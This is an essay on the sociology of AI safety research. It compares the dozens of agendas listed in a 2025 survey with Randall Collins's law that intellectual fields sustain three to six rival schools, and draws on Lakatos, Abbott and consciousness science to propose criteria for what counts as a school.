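# Counting alignment camps: dozens of research agendas and a handful of rival schools

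## What is being counted, and why the two numbers seem to conflict

Technical AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from doing large, unintended harm. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a series of annual surveys, is largely a list of the field's research agendas. There are about seventy, according to the survey's *Methodology* page.

A much smaller number comes from the sociology of philosophy. The sociologist Randall Collins (2002), in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, summarised a comparative study of philosophers in Europe and Asia from antiquity onwards. A lively intellectual community, he found, typically has three or more recognisably different positions, but rarely as many as six. His book *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998) gives the range as three to six schools that reproduce themselves for more than one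 or two generations. Collins calls this the law of small numbers. (A statistical fallacy of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

The two numbers look incompatible. If every agenda were a school and the law held for AI safety, at most six of the seventy would have successors, and the rest would be gone within a generation or two.

That reasoning mixes up two kinds of thing and two spans of time. The Arb Research list covers work from the twelve months to 30 November 2025, while Collins's law concerns lineages that last longer than thirty years. AI safety as an organised field is little more than two decades old, so it is too early to tell whether any of its agendas will last that long.

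### The field and three of its agendas

The word "technical" excludes law, policy and strategy. Arb Research also excludes misuse, where a person uses a working system to cause harm. The core of the remaining work is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its designers or users want, including in situations its training did not cover. Other researchers prepare for the possibility that alignment fails. Some build monitors for systems that might be working against their operators, and others test models for dangerous abilities.

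Three agendas give an idea of the range.

Sparse coding belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. A language model passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer. Researchers who use sparse coding think these numbers mix several concepts together, so they rewrite each list as a sum of a few components from a very large set. They hope each component represents one thing a human can recognise. If that works, researchers might be able to use some of the components to detect deception.

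Debate is a research agenda for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Those people can no longer just mark the systems' answers, so researchers have AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. They are betting that a true claim is, in the end, easier to defend convincingly than a false one.

Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study what it means for anything to have goals, make decisions or form abstractions. Its practitioners want a theory that would still hold for systems far more capable than today's. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, though the shares are unstable for any year with fewer than fifty papers. The work has not stopped, since Arb Research still found ten outputs in the year it covered.

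These agendas differ in method, the skills they need and the part of the problem they address. It is much less clear that they are rivals, since a researcher could work on both sparse coding and debate without contradiction.

### Agenda, school, camp, cluster

An agenda is a line of research with shared methods or aims, as listed in a survey of the field. The Arb Research compilers acknowledge that the notion is loose, since what unites an agenda may be its methods, its aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Each agenda adds one to the total, whatever its size. The compilers estimate that sparse coding occupies the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers, while "tiling agents", the study of how a system could modify itself and keep its goals, occupies one to ten.

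A school has to meet a stricter standard. In Collins's sense, it must define itself against rivals and recruit successors across generations. A line of work with no opponents therefore doesn't count, nor does a dispute that ends when its participants retire. His examples of schools include the logical positivists and the existentialist phenomenologists of the 1930s, who each practised the kind of philosophy the other group thought most meaningless. Schools compete for what he calls attention space, people's limited capacity to notice, argue with and remember positions.

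A camp is a group within AI safety whose members supposedly share a diagnosis of the problem and disagree with other groups about it. *What just happened*, a retrospective essay on the last decade of alignment research, takes one side in such a disagreement. It argues that the field should produce a new science, with concepts as far-reaching as those of Newtonian mechanics, and objects that most researchers have settled for an "engineering" mentality, improving existing systems a step at a time. The essay identifies agent foundations as the only subfield that consistently aims at this kind of scientific progress. Someone who thinks intelligence is too messy for such theories will want the effort to go into engineering instead.

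*Five clusters of alignment researchers*, an insider's attempt to map all such disagreements, sorts people into five groups by how they think about the risk from AI, and warns that any such division is "very lossy". This report calls those groups camps. Calling any of them a school would require further evidence, because people can share a diagnosis and have opponents without having successors.

In this report, "cluster" means only a group that a statistical procedure finds in texts, co-author links or survey answers. Its members may use the same vocabulary and write papers together but still disagree about whether the work will be of any use.

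### Ten researchers, counted four ways

An invented example shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose a field has ten researchers and a survey lists twelve agendas. Agendas 1 to 5 concern the insides of models, 6 to 9 concern supervision, and 10 to 12 are mathematical theory. Each researcher works on two agendas.

An analyst finds clusters by linking researchers who share an agenda and grouping everyone connected by a chain of links. To find camps, the analyst asks each researcher whether improving present methods step by step will be enough to keep much more capable systems safe, or whether a new theory is needed.

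| Researcher | Agendas | Cluster | Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 | Insides | Step by step |
| Ben | 2, 3 | Insides | Step by step |
| Carla | 3, 4 | Insides | Step by step |
| Dev | 4, 5 | Insides | New theory |
| Emil | 6, 7 | Supervision | Step by step |
| Fay | 7, 8 | Supervision | Step by step |
| Gus | 8, 9 | Supervision | New theory |
| Hana | 10, 11 | Theory | New theory |
| Ivo | 11, 12 | Theory | New theory |
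| Jo | 10, 12 | Theory | New theory |

So the same ten people can be counted as twelve agendas, three clusters or two camps, and all three counts are correct. There are more agendas than researchers because people divide their time among agendas. People in the same cluster can belong to different camps. Carla works on agenda 4 because she expects it to make systems safe, while Dev works on it because he hopes it will supply data for a theory. Gus works with Fay on agenda 8 but thinks it only buys time.

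Each number can also change without the others changing. If Fay also takes up agenda 3, she links the people who study insides to the people who study supervision, and the three clusters become two, but there are still twelve agendas and two camps. If the analyst instead requires two shared agendas for a link, the original table splits into ten clusters of one person each, because no pair shares more than one. If an editor decides that agendas 10 and 11 are the same, the list drops to eleven, but the work of Hana, Ivo and Jo doesn't change.

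The table has no column for schools because nothing in it could show whether either camp is one. That would require checking, a generation later, whether either camp had recruited successors who still defined themselves against the other.

Some real researchers work on more agendas than the invented ones. Arb Research lists Jacob Steinhardt under at least five, including extracting the knowledge hidden in a model's activations and training models to explain their own workings. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, also appears under at least five, including lie detection and the comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. Adding up the names under each agenda would count each man at least five times.

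### What could reconcile the numbers

There are several ways in which seventy agendas and three to six schools could both be right, and each would leave different traces.

Most of the agendas may die out. Collins holds that when positions multiply, the surplus ones fail to win followers and disappear. If that is happening here, the list was made at a crowded moment, and most of its entries will end up in the "Graveyard", Arb Research's heading for agendas known to be inactive. Evidence for this would be agendas that lose people and papers year after year, without the same ideas turning up elsewhere under a new name. The shrinking share of the field's papers on agent foundations is weaker evidence, because a line of work can shrink for a long time and still train successors.

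Or dozens of agendas may survive but form alliances around a handful of positions. Collins also found that positions losing their material support tend to merge into a common defence, while well-supported ones split. The list of agendas would barely change, but researchers from different agendas would start to defend one another, arguing from the same diagnosis against the same opponents.

A third possibility is that the agendas are a division of labour, to which the law does not apply. A car maker has one team for brakes and another for airbags, and nobody expects one to drive out the other. Collins applies the law only to philosophy, the social sciences and the humanities, and leaves aside how far the natural sciences have reached consensus and what social organisation produced it. AI safety resembles both groups of fields, since it includes experiments as well as arguments about systems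 that do not yet exist.

Collins's theory also allows a version of this answer in which the law still holds. He treats every specialty as a separate attention space, so the seventy agendas might belong to many different arguments, each with a few sides. Twelve specialties with six positions each would have room for seventy-two. Either version depends on whether researchers with different agendas use each other's results, as people sharing out a job do, or attack each other's premises, as members of rival schools do.

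Finally, the count may depend on who draws the list. The Arb Research compilers split and merged agendas as they went along, and in *Methodology* they call the resulting taxonomy "specific to this year". Other people cut the same ground differently:

- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of what the field should work on, has a few broad chapters. One subsection deals with "System Evaluations". Arb Research has twelve separate entries for evaluations, from tests of autonomy to tests of whether a model can copy itself.
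- *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, opens with the problem of teaching a model human-aligned objectives and goes on to supervising work that people cannot easily check. The main split in the Arb Research list is between methods that treat a model as a black box and methods that look inside.

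A list can divide alignment research into broad or narrow agendas without being wrong, and that choice largely determines how many agendas end up on it. The smaller number may also reflect the list-maker's choices, since somebody has to decide where one philosophical school stops and the next begins. This would be less of a concern if different people using different methods kept arriving at similar counts.

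More than one of these answers can be true. A finely divided list might turn thirty distinct lines of work into seventy entries, and half of the thirty might still die out. But the answers have different implications for consolidation, meaning a fall in the number of separate agendas or camps as they die out, merge or form alliances. If either of the first two is right, we should expect consolidation. If the agendas are a division of labour, there is no particular reason to expect it, and the list could keep growing as long as there are new jobs to do. If the total mostly reflects editing, a shorter list next year would be poor evidence of consolidation, because the compilers could merge ten pairs of entries without any researcher changing what they work on.

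## Why Collins expects only three to six schools

Collins sets out the law of small numbers in the third chapter of *The Sociology of Philosophies*, which is about ancient Greece. His range of three to six schools is approximate, and he counts only schools that belong to one argumentative community and reproduce themselves for more than one or two generations.

An argumentative community consists of people who answer one another, so Collins would count schools separately for two groups that never read each other. The law applies only while people are producing new ideas. Collins accepts that a single position can dominate an intellectual world, but he regards such periods as stagnant.

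### The lower limit

Collins thinks intellectuals win attention by giving each other something to argue about. Someone who only settles a question attracts less notice than someone whose work raises new ones. On this view, to fail at philosophy is "to find no one to try to refute you", according to a 1999 review of the book in The New York Review of Books.

A position therefore needs an opponent, which supplies part of its content. Suppose one group holds that knowledge comes from reason. Another group can make its name by holding that knowledge comes from the senses, and both will sharpen their claims as they answer each other. A third group can then define itself by rejecting both views and arguing that neither reason nor the senses can give us knowledge. A third group can also try to reconcile the two sides.

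*The Law of Small Numbers* (2007), a blog post about the book, describes this half of the law as fairly easy to accept. According to the post, the "pox on both your houses" position tends to attract people who like paradoxes and often promote a distinctive way of life.

The argument explains a minimum of two better than a minimum of three. A dispute needs two sides, but a third position is only an opportunity that somebody usually takes. Collins sometimes puts the minimum at two rival thinkers and describes three or more positions as the typical case.

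### The upper limit

The upper limit depends on what happens to latecomers. Famous teachers have many pupils, and Collins thinks the people near the centre of a debate often produce more good ideas than the field has room to discuss. Each newcomer has to show how a new position differs from those already under discussion. This gets harder as positions multiply, and readers start to treat a new one as a version of something they already know. Its author then gets few replies and few students. Some authors give up. Others follow a better-known thinker, write commentaries, or apply somebody else's theory to a narrow subject. Without pupils to carry it on, the position disappears in the next generation.

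Arthur Schopenhauer is Collins's example of a thinker whom this process squeezed out. He had studied under Fichte, one of the leading German Idealists, and had good connections in Goethe's circle. But when he lectured in Berlin in 1820, Hegel was already becoming the dominant Idealist, and others had taken the remaining places. His contemporaries saw his philosophy of the will as a variant of Fichte's, and his lectures failed. He was lucky to live into the 1850s, when a reaction against Hegel made room for him. Wagner and Nietzsche were among his later followers. A position that loses the contest for attention can still come back if somebody preserves the texts.

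Alliances also keep the number of schools down. People who want to attack a rival effectively need support, so they have to acknowledge the value of somebody else's work. Collins thinks this turns a potentially endless set of disagreements into a division among a few well-known schools.

Collins's claim that strong positions split and weak ones unite helps explain why the number of schools stays roughly constant when money and jobs move. The German Idealists led the university reforms of the early nineteenth century and then split, because their success had left them more places to fill. The medieval scholastics united as they lost ground to Descartes and his allies. In the early seventeenth century, Francisco Suárez combined the doctrines of Thomas Aquinas's and Duns Scotus's followers, who had been bitter rivals for centuries.

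### The historical evidence

Collins mapped the teachers, pupils, allies and opponents of 136 major, 366 secondary and 2,152 minor philosophers in seven communities from ancient Greece to Japan. In Hellenistic Greece, four main schools argued with each other for several centuries: Plato's Academy, the Aristotelians, the Stoics and the Epicureans. Medieval India had six orthodox Hindu schools, and late medieval Christendom had Thomists, Scotists and nominalists. Greece had too many schools in the decades after Socrates died, which Collins calls a "small numbers crisis". Socrates' pupils and their successors formed the Academy and the Cyrenaic, Megarian, Elian and Cynic schools, which made at least seven groups with the followers of Democritus and the remaining Pythagoreans. The Cyrenaics, Megarians and Elians later died out, while the Academy became one of the four Hellenistic schools.

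The sequence fits the law, but crowding may not be the whole explanation. The schools that died out began in Cyrene, Megara and Elis, while the Academy was in Athens, where most of the debate took place. Collins could reply that people far from the centre of a debate are the ones who lose attention. That may be right, but then it is hard to tell whether these schools died because there were too many or because they were far from Athens. The Cynics are also a difficult case for the law, since they lasted into Roman times, though more as a way of life than as a party to technical disputes.

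### Where does six come from?

*The Law of Small Numbers* lists the law among the book's "most important and least explained" points. Its author can see why there should be at least three positions but only guesses at the reason for the maximum, which may be that people can't keep track of more than about six positions opposed to their own.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books defends the upper limit on similar grounds. The reviewer thinks a philosopher who is busy developing new ideas can be expected to know two or three rival positions well enough to answer them. Bertrand Russell, for instance, argued against the idealists and later Henri Bergson and the pragmatists, but showed no awareness of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Including the philosopher's own position, however, this argument gives a total of only three or four, so it doesn't explain why the upper limit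 is six.

Arithmetic doesn't explain a limit of six either. If there is a dispute between every pair of positions, *n* positions produce *n*(*n* − 1)/2 disputes, which means three for three positions, fifteen for six and twenty-one for seven. The whole debate quickly becomes harder to follow as positions are added, but there is no sudden jump between six and seven.

Collins can reply that the law is a generalisation from history, and that a regularity can be real before anyone has explained it. He has called his own formulations primitive, and he thinks the upper limit may be different in art, music and literature. *Intellectual Networks*, an essay on the book, describes the precision of "3 and 6" as "possibly unjustifiable", and the blog post *Science is a Small-Numbers Operation, After All* (2007) gives the maximum as six or seven, "eight at the outside". The difference between six and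 eight hardly matters for a comparison with seventy agendas.

The missing explanation matters more when someone applies the law to a new kind of community. If we don't know why the limit is about six, we can't tell whether it would be the same in a field with more people, or one that conducts most of its arguments online. Collins thinks electronic communication makes little difference, because he believes face-to-face meetings drive intellectual change. But he also thinks the growth of universities since the 1950s has put great strain on the attention space and left intellectuals without a central set of disputes. In 2002 he still applied the law to present-day thought, but his systematic evidence comes from a history that stops at around 1935, before the period that most resembles the present.

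### Counting schools in hindsight

The number may also reflect how people classified the philosophies. The New York Review of Books suggests that Collins took his upper limit from the traditional lists of Indian and Chinese philosophy, each of which names six classical schools. List-makers may have stopped at six to keep the lists tidy or easy to teach. The Indian list covers only orthodox Hindu schools, so any active Buddhist or Jain schools would raise the total.

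Analysts also have some choice in where they draw a community's borders. According to the same review, modern Western philosophy has usually had no more than three positions within any one national or linguistic region. Britain in the 1920s and 1930s had idealists, realists and positivists. Phenomenology was then attracting a lot of attention in France but hardly any in Britain, while logical positivism had only two adherents in France. An analyst would therefore count three schools in Britain but more in western Europe as a whole. Anyone who chooses the border after seeing the count can easily get a number between three and six.

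A defender of Collins would say that the choice isn't completely free, because letters, reviews and lecture lists record who answered whom. The Channel was a real border if philosophers on either side ignored each other. This is a good reply for well-documented periods, but it is weaker for ancient ones because most of the records are gone.

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, criticises Collins's sources. Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, points out that they are mainly twentieth-century histories of philosophy written by professionals, and argues that these histories are "relatively airbrushed". Collins ranks philosophers by the number of pages they receive in such works, so in Fuller's view he repeats the discipline's flattering picture of itself. In a second review, Fuller (2000), in *Social Epistemology*, gives the example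 of Machiavelli, whom Collins hardly mentions and whose concerns came from law, politics and ethics rather than logic or metaphysics.

Fuller mainly objects to a narrow idea of who was a philosopher, but the problem could affect the count of schools too. Textbook writers have a limited number of chapters and need to arrange a crowded period under a few headings. If Collins counts those headings, he may be measuring how historians organise books.

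Some evidence counts against this suspicion. Collins used detailed multi-volume histories, and his tables include obscure members of the school of Elis, such as Anchipylus and Moschus, so his sources preserve at least some of the losers. On the other hand, The New York Review of Books notes that he adjusts the rankings to suit a related claim, that every generation has at least two major philosophers. To find enough of them in Greece, he has to give top rank to Anaximander, even though only one sentence of his writing survives.

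A fairer test would define "school" in advance and count schools from records made before anyone knew which would last. Historians can't do this for the pupils of Socrates, but they could for AI safety, where much of the debate takes place in dated papers and posts.

### Networks, emotions and the content of ideas

In *Elias and the Sociology of Ideas* (2016), Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a sociologist then at Berkeley, questions Collins's account of where ideas come from. Collins traces creativity to personal contact between important thinkers, who gain confidence and drive, or "emotional energy", from their encounters. Gilbert tests this theory on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, whom Collins connects to the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling. Kierkegaard did attend Schelling's lectures, but they disappointed him, and there is no evidence that he sought a conversation with Schelling.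 He had already written many of the fragments that open *Either/Or*, his first major work, in his early twenties.

Gilbert thinks the more important influences were in Copenhagen, among literary critics and churchmen such as Johan Ludvig Heiberg and Bishop Mynster. Collins's method can't give these people much weight because it treats only canonical philosophers as powerful contacts. Gilbert also calls emotional energy a "black box" because Collins says it becomes active when two philosophers meet but doesn't explain how it produces a new idea.

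These problems are serious for a theory of creativity, but less serious for the law of small numbers. The law concerns what happens to positions once they exist, and to explain that, Collins needs only limited attention and a failure to recruit. Gilbert's argument would affect the number of schools if Copenhagen, or places like it, had lasting schools that the standard histories ignored.

Other critics also accept some parts of Collins's theory more readily than others. *What Collins's The Sociology of Philosophies Says about Sociological Theory* finds the notion of emotions vague and unproductive but accepts the struggle over attention space and applies it to sociology itself. Lundberg (2014), in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, prefers the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's model, in which thinkers compete for position within a "field" that has its own stakes and rules, but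 regards both this model and Collins's attention space as an advance on older theories that explained ideas directly by the thinker's social group. The idea that intellectuals compete for limited attention therefore has more support than the claim that only three to six schools can survive.

A review in the New York Review of Books makes a different objection, that Collins leaves out what the philosophers were arguing about. Russell rejected idealism because he thought it was false, not because a place happened to be free. Collins denies dismissing the search for truth and describes truth as an ideal that holds the intellectual community together. But his theory does not explain why one new idea attracts followers and another doesn't. In AI safety, a line of work may disappear because nobody noticed it or because an experiment showed that it didn't work. Collins's law describes only the first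 kind of loss, but the count would fall in the same way in both cases.

### What the law predicts for a young field

If Collins is right, a lively young field should soon contain at least two positions, each defined by its opposition to the other, and probably a third whose supporters reject both. It may contain more than six for a while, before several die out in the next generation.

Collins would also expect new jobs and money to encourage the leading position to divide, since its members no longer need to stand together. A loss of support should push weak positions into alliances. So the law gives some reason to expect new divisions as long as a field is expanding, even if it predicts losses in the long run.

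The tone of the disputes should also change. Collins expects the most bitter attacks from people who had good teachers and good ideas but are beginning to lose out, usually as they move from early to mid-career.

The law doesn't predict how many research agendas a survey will list, since an agenda doesn't need rivals or successors. It also can't identify the survivors in advance or show that they deserved to survive. Most importantly, it gives no timetable for the next five or ten years. Collins points out that different kinds of competition have different time scales. He doesn't count the far more than six makers of personal computers in the 1980s as a counterexample, because his law concerns much longer-lived networks.

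### The length of a generation

Collins takes a generation to be about thirty-three years, roughly an author's productive life, so his first readers, in 1998, were living only five generations after Hegel.

The phrase "more than one or two generations" is somewhat unclear about how long a school must last. The New York Review of Books interprets it as at least two generations, or sixty-six years. One of its examples is the Scottish school of common sense, which ran from Thomas Reid (died 1796) to Henry Mansel (died 1871). *The Law of Small Numbers* reports a stricter standard of at least three generations to judge whether a school has been creative.

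If we date AI safety as an organised field from 2000, which is fairly early, these standards give the following results.

| Requirement | Years | Earliest date for a test |
|---|---|---|
| One generation | 33 | 2033 |
| Two generations | 66 | 2066 |
| Three generations | 99 | 2099 |

So nobody can test the law there yet, even by the loosest standard. Many of the founders' first pupils are still early in their careers. Losses of people or papers over a few years might be the start of the process Collins describes, but they could also be ordinary changes of fashion.

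Collins's evidence for a limit of three to six schools comes from positions that outlived the careers of their founders. Generations could be counted differently in AI safety, where a person can go from student to supervisor in about five years. If we counted training cohorts, the field would already be several generations old. But applying Collins's limit to cohorts would be a new hypothesis, because his evidence gives no reason to think the same limit holds for positions that outlast a few rounds of students.

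### Fast-moving science

In the book, Collins treats modern natural science as a different case. He thinks that until about 1600, astronomy, anatomy and medicine followed the law much as philosophy did. Then European researchers began to develop and combine laboratory equipment and mathematical techniques that kept producing new results. He calls the outcome "rapid-discovery science". Its members still argue about the latest findings, but they settle each controversy and build on the answer, because anyone who stays with an old quarrel falls behind. Rival positions exist at the research front, but they seldom last long enough to become schools.

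Collins sees a sign of this in priority disputes, where scientists quarrel over who discovered something first. Such a dispute makes sense only if both sides agree on what counts as a discovery. He finds these disputes in mathematics and the natural sciences but rarely in philosophy or the humanities. He doesn't expect the social sciences to join the first group, as he says in the title of another paper, *Why the social sciences won't become high-consensus, rapid-discovery science*.

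*Science is a Small-Numbers Operation, After All* argues that science fits the law. Thousands of groups work along a huge research frontier, but in the post's account only a few gather around each problem, compete to solve it and then move on to another. This is plausible, but it changes the claim. A two-year contest may have only four competitors, but none of them has to recruit a second generation, and the number of contests has no obvious limit.

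Work on sparse coding can behave like rapid-discovery science. Researchers can check whether a component they have found in a model helps to predict or change its behaviour, and others can then use the method or abandon it. It is harder to settle whether step-by-step improvements will keep far more capable future systems safe. People argue about that from theory, analogy and the behaviour of present models, and they can keep disagreeing even when they accept the same experimental results. Collins would expect schools to form under these conditions, but the conditions may not last for a whole generation. If someone builds such systems, researchers will be able to test some of the claims directly, and those parts of the argument could then move as quickly as the experiments.

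## How a research agenda differs from a school

To count the schools in a young field, researchers need a test they can apply to people and papers without waiting a generation. Collins requires a school to have rivals and successors, but his examples are philosophers whose disputes ended long ago. Other writers on science have described similar groups, and their work provides most of a test for active ones.

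### Core claims and rival programmes

Good scientists often keep a theory after an observation has apparently refuted it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) that they are defending a research programme, a series of theories with a shared "hard core" of claims. When a prediction fails, they leave the core alone and change the "protective belt", the extra assumptions that connect the core to observations.

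Lakatos gives the imaginary example of a planet that strays from the path Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian astronomer keeps the laws and suggests that a small unseen planet is pulling on the first one. If telescopes find nothing, perhaps a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. If a satellite finds no cloud, perhaps its instruments are at fault. Lakatos thinks this is reasonable as long as the revisions keep predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true. He calls a programme "degenerating" if its supporters only explain away failures after the event.

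This standard depends on rivals, since a prediction counts as novel only if no rival programme makes it too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. But programmes may not be rivals at first. In Lakatos's account, Newton's theory of light first dealt with refraction and Huygens's with interference, and the two conflicted only as each expanded to cover the other's problems. Two agendas that deal with separate problems today could therefore become rivals later.

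A research agenda can have a hard core of shared claims, but it doesn't need one. For example, people who test AI models for dangerous abilities can share tools and an aim without agreeing on any claim that other researchers reject.

### Groups and movements

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied the groups of people behind theories. He began with the phage group, biologists who studied heredity using viruses that infect bacteria. He then developed a model of the several stages such groups pass through, and applied it to American sociology in 1973. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a group succeeds in this model only if it has a research programme, and most groups fail. The members of a successful group eventually disperse.

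The phage group recruited through a summer course that the physicist Max Delbrück started in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York. Its methods and many of its ideas became part of ordinary molecular biology. A group can therefore disappear because its field has adopted its work. It would still have plenty of successors, but without opponents it would no longer be a school in Collins's sense. Sociologists still use the idea of theory groups, the subject of Parker's *Island Time* (2025).

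The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a theory of "scientific/intellectual movements" in 2005. According to *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post about their article on the blog Understanding Society, they define these as collective efforts to pursue a research programme or project of thought "in the face of resistance" from other scholars. This excludes groups whose ideas nobody disputes. Frickel and Gross expect a movement to arise when prominent people are dissatisfied with the main ideas in their field. They think it is more likely to succeed if it has money and jobs, presents its ideas in a way that appeals to others in the field, and has places to meet possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments.

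A movement can be shorter-lived than a school. Frickel and Gross say movements exist for limited periods, so one could begin, change its field and end within a single career. A school has to keep recruiting people who defend its position against rivals.

The evidence for their theory is also limited. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, Muehlhauser (2014) presents the propositions as a starting point drawn from case studies. Frickel agrees that case studies alone can't show how movements generally arise, and he would like to see systematic comparisons. Understanding Society objects to the name "general theory" for what it considers a set of generalisations about helpful conditions. The theory is still a useful guide to what to look for, even if it can't predict which groups will succeed.

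### Five criteria for a school

These works and Collins's theory suggest five criteria. Three have direct support from at least one of these sources, and the other two are a synthesis.

| Criterion | What an observer should find | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that rivals deny | A claim that members accept and another group rejects | Lakatos; Frickel and Gross |
| Named opponents | Members say whom they disagree with, and those people reply | Collins; Frickel and Gross |
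| Exclusive membership | Nobody can consistently hold both positions at once | Synthesis |
| Teachers and recruits | Students still defend the position once they run their own projects | Collins; Mullins; Frickel and Gross |
| Survival when the method changes | Members pursue the same claim with different tools | Synthesis, extending Lakatos |

The requirement that a school meet all five criteria is also part of the synthesis. Nobody has checked this combination against a large sample of historical schools.

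Membership in a school has to be exclusive. A person can work on several agendas but can't consistently accept both a claim and its denial. This restricts only what people believe, so members of rival schools can still use the same software or write a paper together. People can also change schools. Lakatos notes that when a programme runs into trouble, most scientists shelve it or leave for one that offers "cheaper successes".

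The last criterion separates a position from a technique. Lakatos illustrates this with the English chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, but his followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving chemical purification. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea was unfounded. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues realised that a chemically pure element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights, which physical methods can separate but chemical ones can't. Chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5 because it is a mixture of atoms that weigh about 35 and 37.

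Prout's idea outlived the technique his followers had relied on. But Lakatos says this success also required changing the meaning of "pure element", so it's debatable how much of the original claim survived. The same difficulty could arise with any long-lived position.

Frickel and Gross would allow a movement to define itself by a new method. Such a movement could be important and still fail this criterion, because members who share only a technique will have no position left to defend when a better technique appears.

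### Abbott and the problem of levels

Even if everyone accepted the five criteria, they could still disagree about the number of schools. University of Chicago sociologist Andrew Abbott explains why in *Chaos of Disciplines*. He argues that social scientists divide their subjects by simple oppositions and then repeat the same opposition inside each half.

In *Después de Chaos*, a later summary of the argument, Abbott (2016) gives the example of quantitative and qualitative research. Some quantitative researchers estimate causes, while others use numbers mainly to describe patterns, which makes their work qualitative by comparison. Some qualitative researchers code cultural material to measure it, while others write purely interpretive studies of how people live. An observer counts two groups after the first division and four after the second.

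If every group splits in two each round, *k* rounds produce 2*ᵏ* groups. Two rounds give four, which is within Collins's range, and six give sixty-four, which is close to the number of agendas in the Arb Research survey. Real fields don't divide this evenly, so the match is a coincidence, but the arithmetic shows how two careful people could get such different totals from the same field.

The labels researchers give themselves don't show where to stop dividing them into smaller camps. Abbott points out that a "positivist" in one argument may be "interpretive" in another, because each word only describes a position relative to somebody else's. A person who calls herself an empiricist might be contrasting herself with theorists in general or with slightly more theoretical colleagues.

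Smaller groups don't always fit neatly inside larger ones either. Some historians adopted the causal methods of social science, and some sociologists began to explain events through narrative. Abbott says the historians ended up closer in method to quantitative social scientists than to most other historians, and the sociologists closer to mainstream history than to mainstream sociology. Both groups kept their professional identities. A count based on method would therefore put each group in a different camp than a count based on professional identity.

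The number also depends on whether people's positions in one dispute predict their positions in others. Abbott lists six disputes in late twentieth-century social science, including realism against the view that people construct social facts, and general knowledge against knowledge tied to a place. With two sides to each, there are sixty-four possible combinations. But if everybody who takes one side in the first dispute takes the matching side in the other five, there are only two groups. Abbott thinks most researchers were fairly close to this.

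The defeat of one school may not reduce the number of schools for long. In American sociology in the 1970s, theorists who emphasised conflict defeated those who emphasised consensus. The winners then faced economists who explained society by the choices of competing individuals, and in response they had to defend the stability of social institutions, which had been part of the consensus theorists' position.

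Abbott contrasts these repeated oppositions with ordinary specialisation. Biology has divided into ecology, genetics, microbiology and other fields without each one having to oppose the rest. He thinks this kind of growth depends on a supply of new resources, and that the cycle of division and conflict is more likely when resources are scarce. A well-funded field could therefore add many research agendas without forming any new schools.

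The five criteria don't determine how finely to divide a field into schools. Abbott, for example, mentions vulgar, cultural and structural Marxism in American universities. Marxism as a whole might meet every criterion in its dispute with other social theories, and each variety might meet them in its disputes with the other two. An analyst could reasonably count one school or three, but not four, which would count both Marxism and its varieties. The analyst would also have to count competing theories at the same level.

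At best, an analyst can name the question that divides people, choose a level before counting, and check whether the count changes at the next level. These steps matter less if researchers can settle the dispute by experiment. Abbott takes his examples from the social sciences and says natural scientists aim to fit narrower theories inside more general ones.

### Consciousness science: long lists and a few main theories

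Consciousness science, the study of how experience arises and relates to the brain, has both very long and very short lists of theories. *A Landscape of Consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) is usually said to cover more than two hundred. That count is approximate at best, because the entries in the review's outline vary widely in scope. The outline lists both "Mathematical Theories" and "Doyle's Experience Recorder and Reproducer" as single entries.

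Anil Seth and Tim Bayne's 2022 review covers only neurobiological theories. It lists twenty-two, according to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025). Another review, *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, found twenty-nine theories in sixty-eight articles. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists more than forty theories and philosophical positions, but its entries are at different levels of generality. For example, physicalism, the view that everything is physical, has its own entry, and so do its reductive and non-reductive versions.

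Researchers chose four leading theories, then collected 412 experiments whose authors interpreted the results in light of at least one of them. The figure of four therefore reflects the researchers' choice and doesn't show that the literature falls into four groups. The collection also doesn't show how many other experiments dealt only with theories outside the four.

Better evidence comes from comparing different people's short lists. Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing theories of consciousness*, name these four as notable theories:

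- Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.
- Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system forms a whole that is more than its separate parts.
- Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state.
- Recurrent processing theory attributes conscious perception to feedback between areas of the brain.

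*Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* also discusses four major theories, but replaces recurrent processing with predictive processing, which explains experience by the brain's guesses about its body and surroundings. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* counts four by grouping predictive processing and feedback theories together. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) report on a 2022 debate that included all five as separate theories, but note that the five cover only part of the field.

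These short lists agree on three theories and differ about how to count the other two. According to *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, the philosopher Ned Block divides the field into three categories: biological theories, higher-order theories, and a combined category for global workspace and information integration. His total is close to the others, but he combines two theories whose supporters have spent years testing them against each other, so similar totals don't necessarily refer to the same groups.

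### Testing two of the theories

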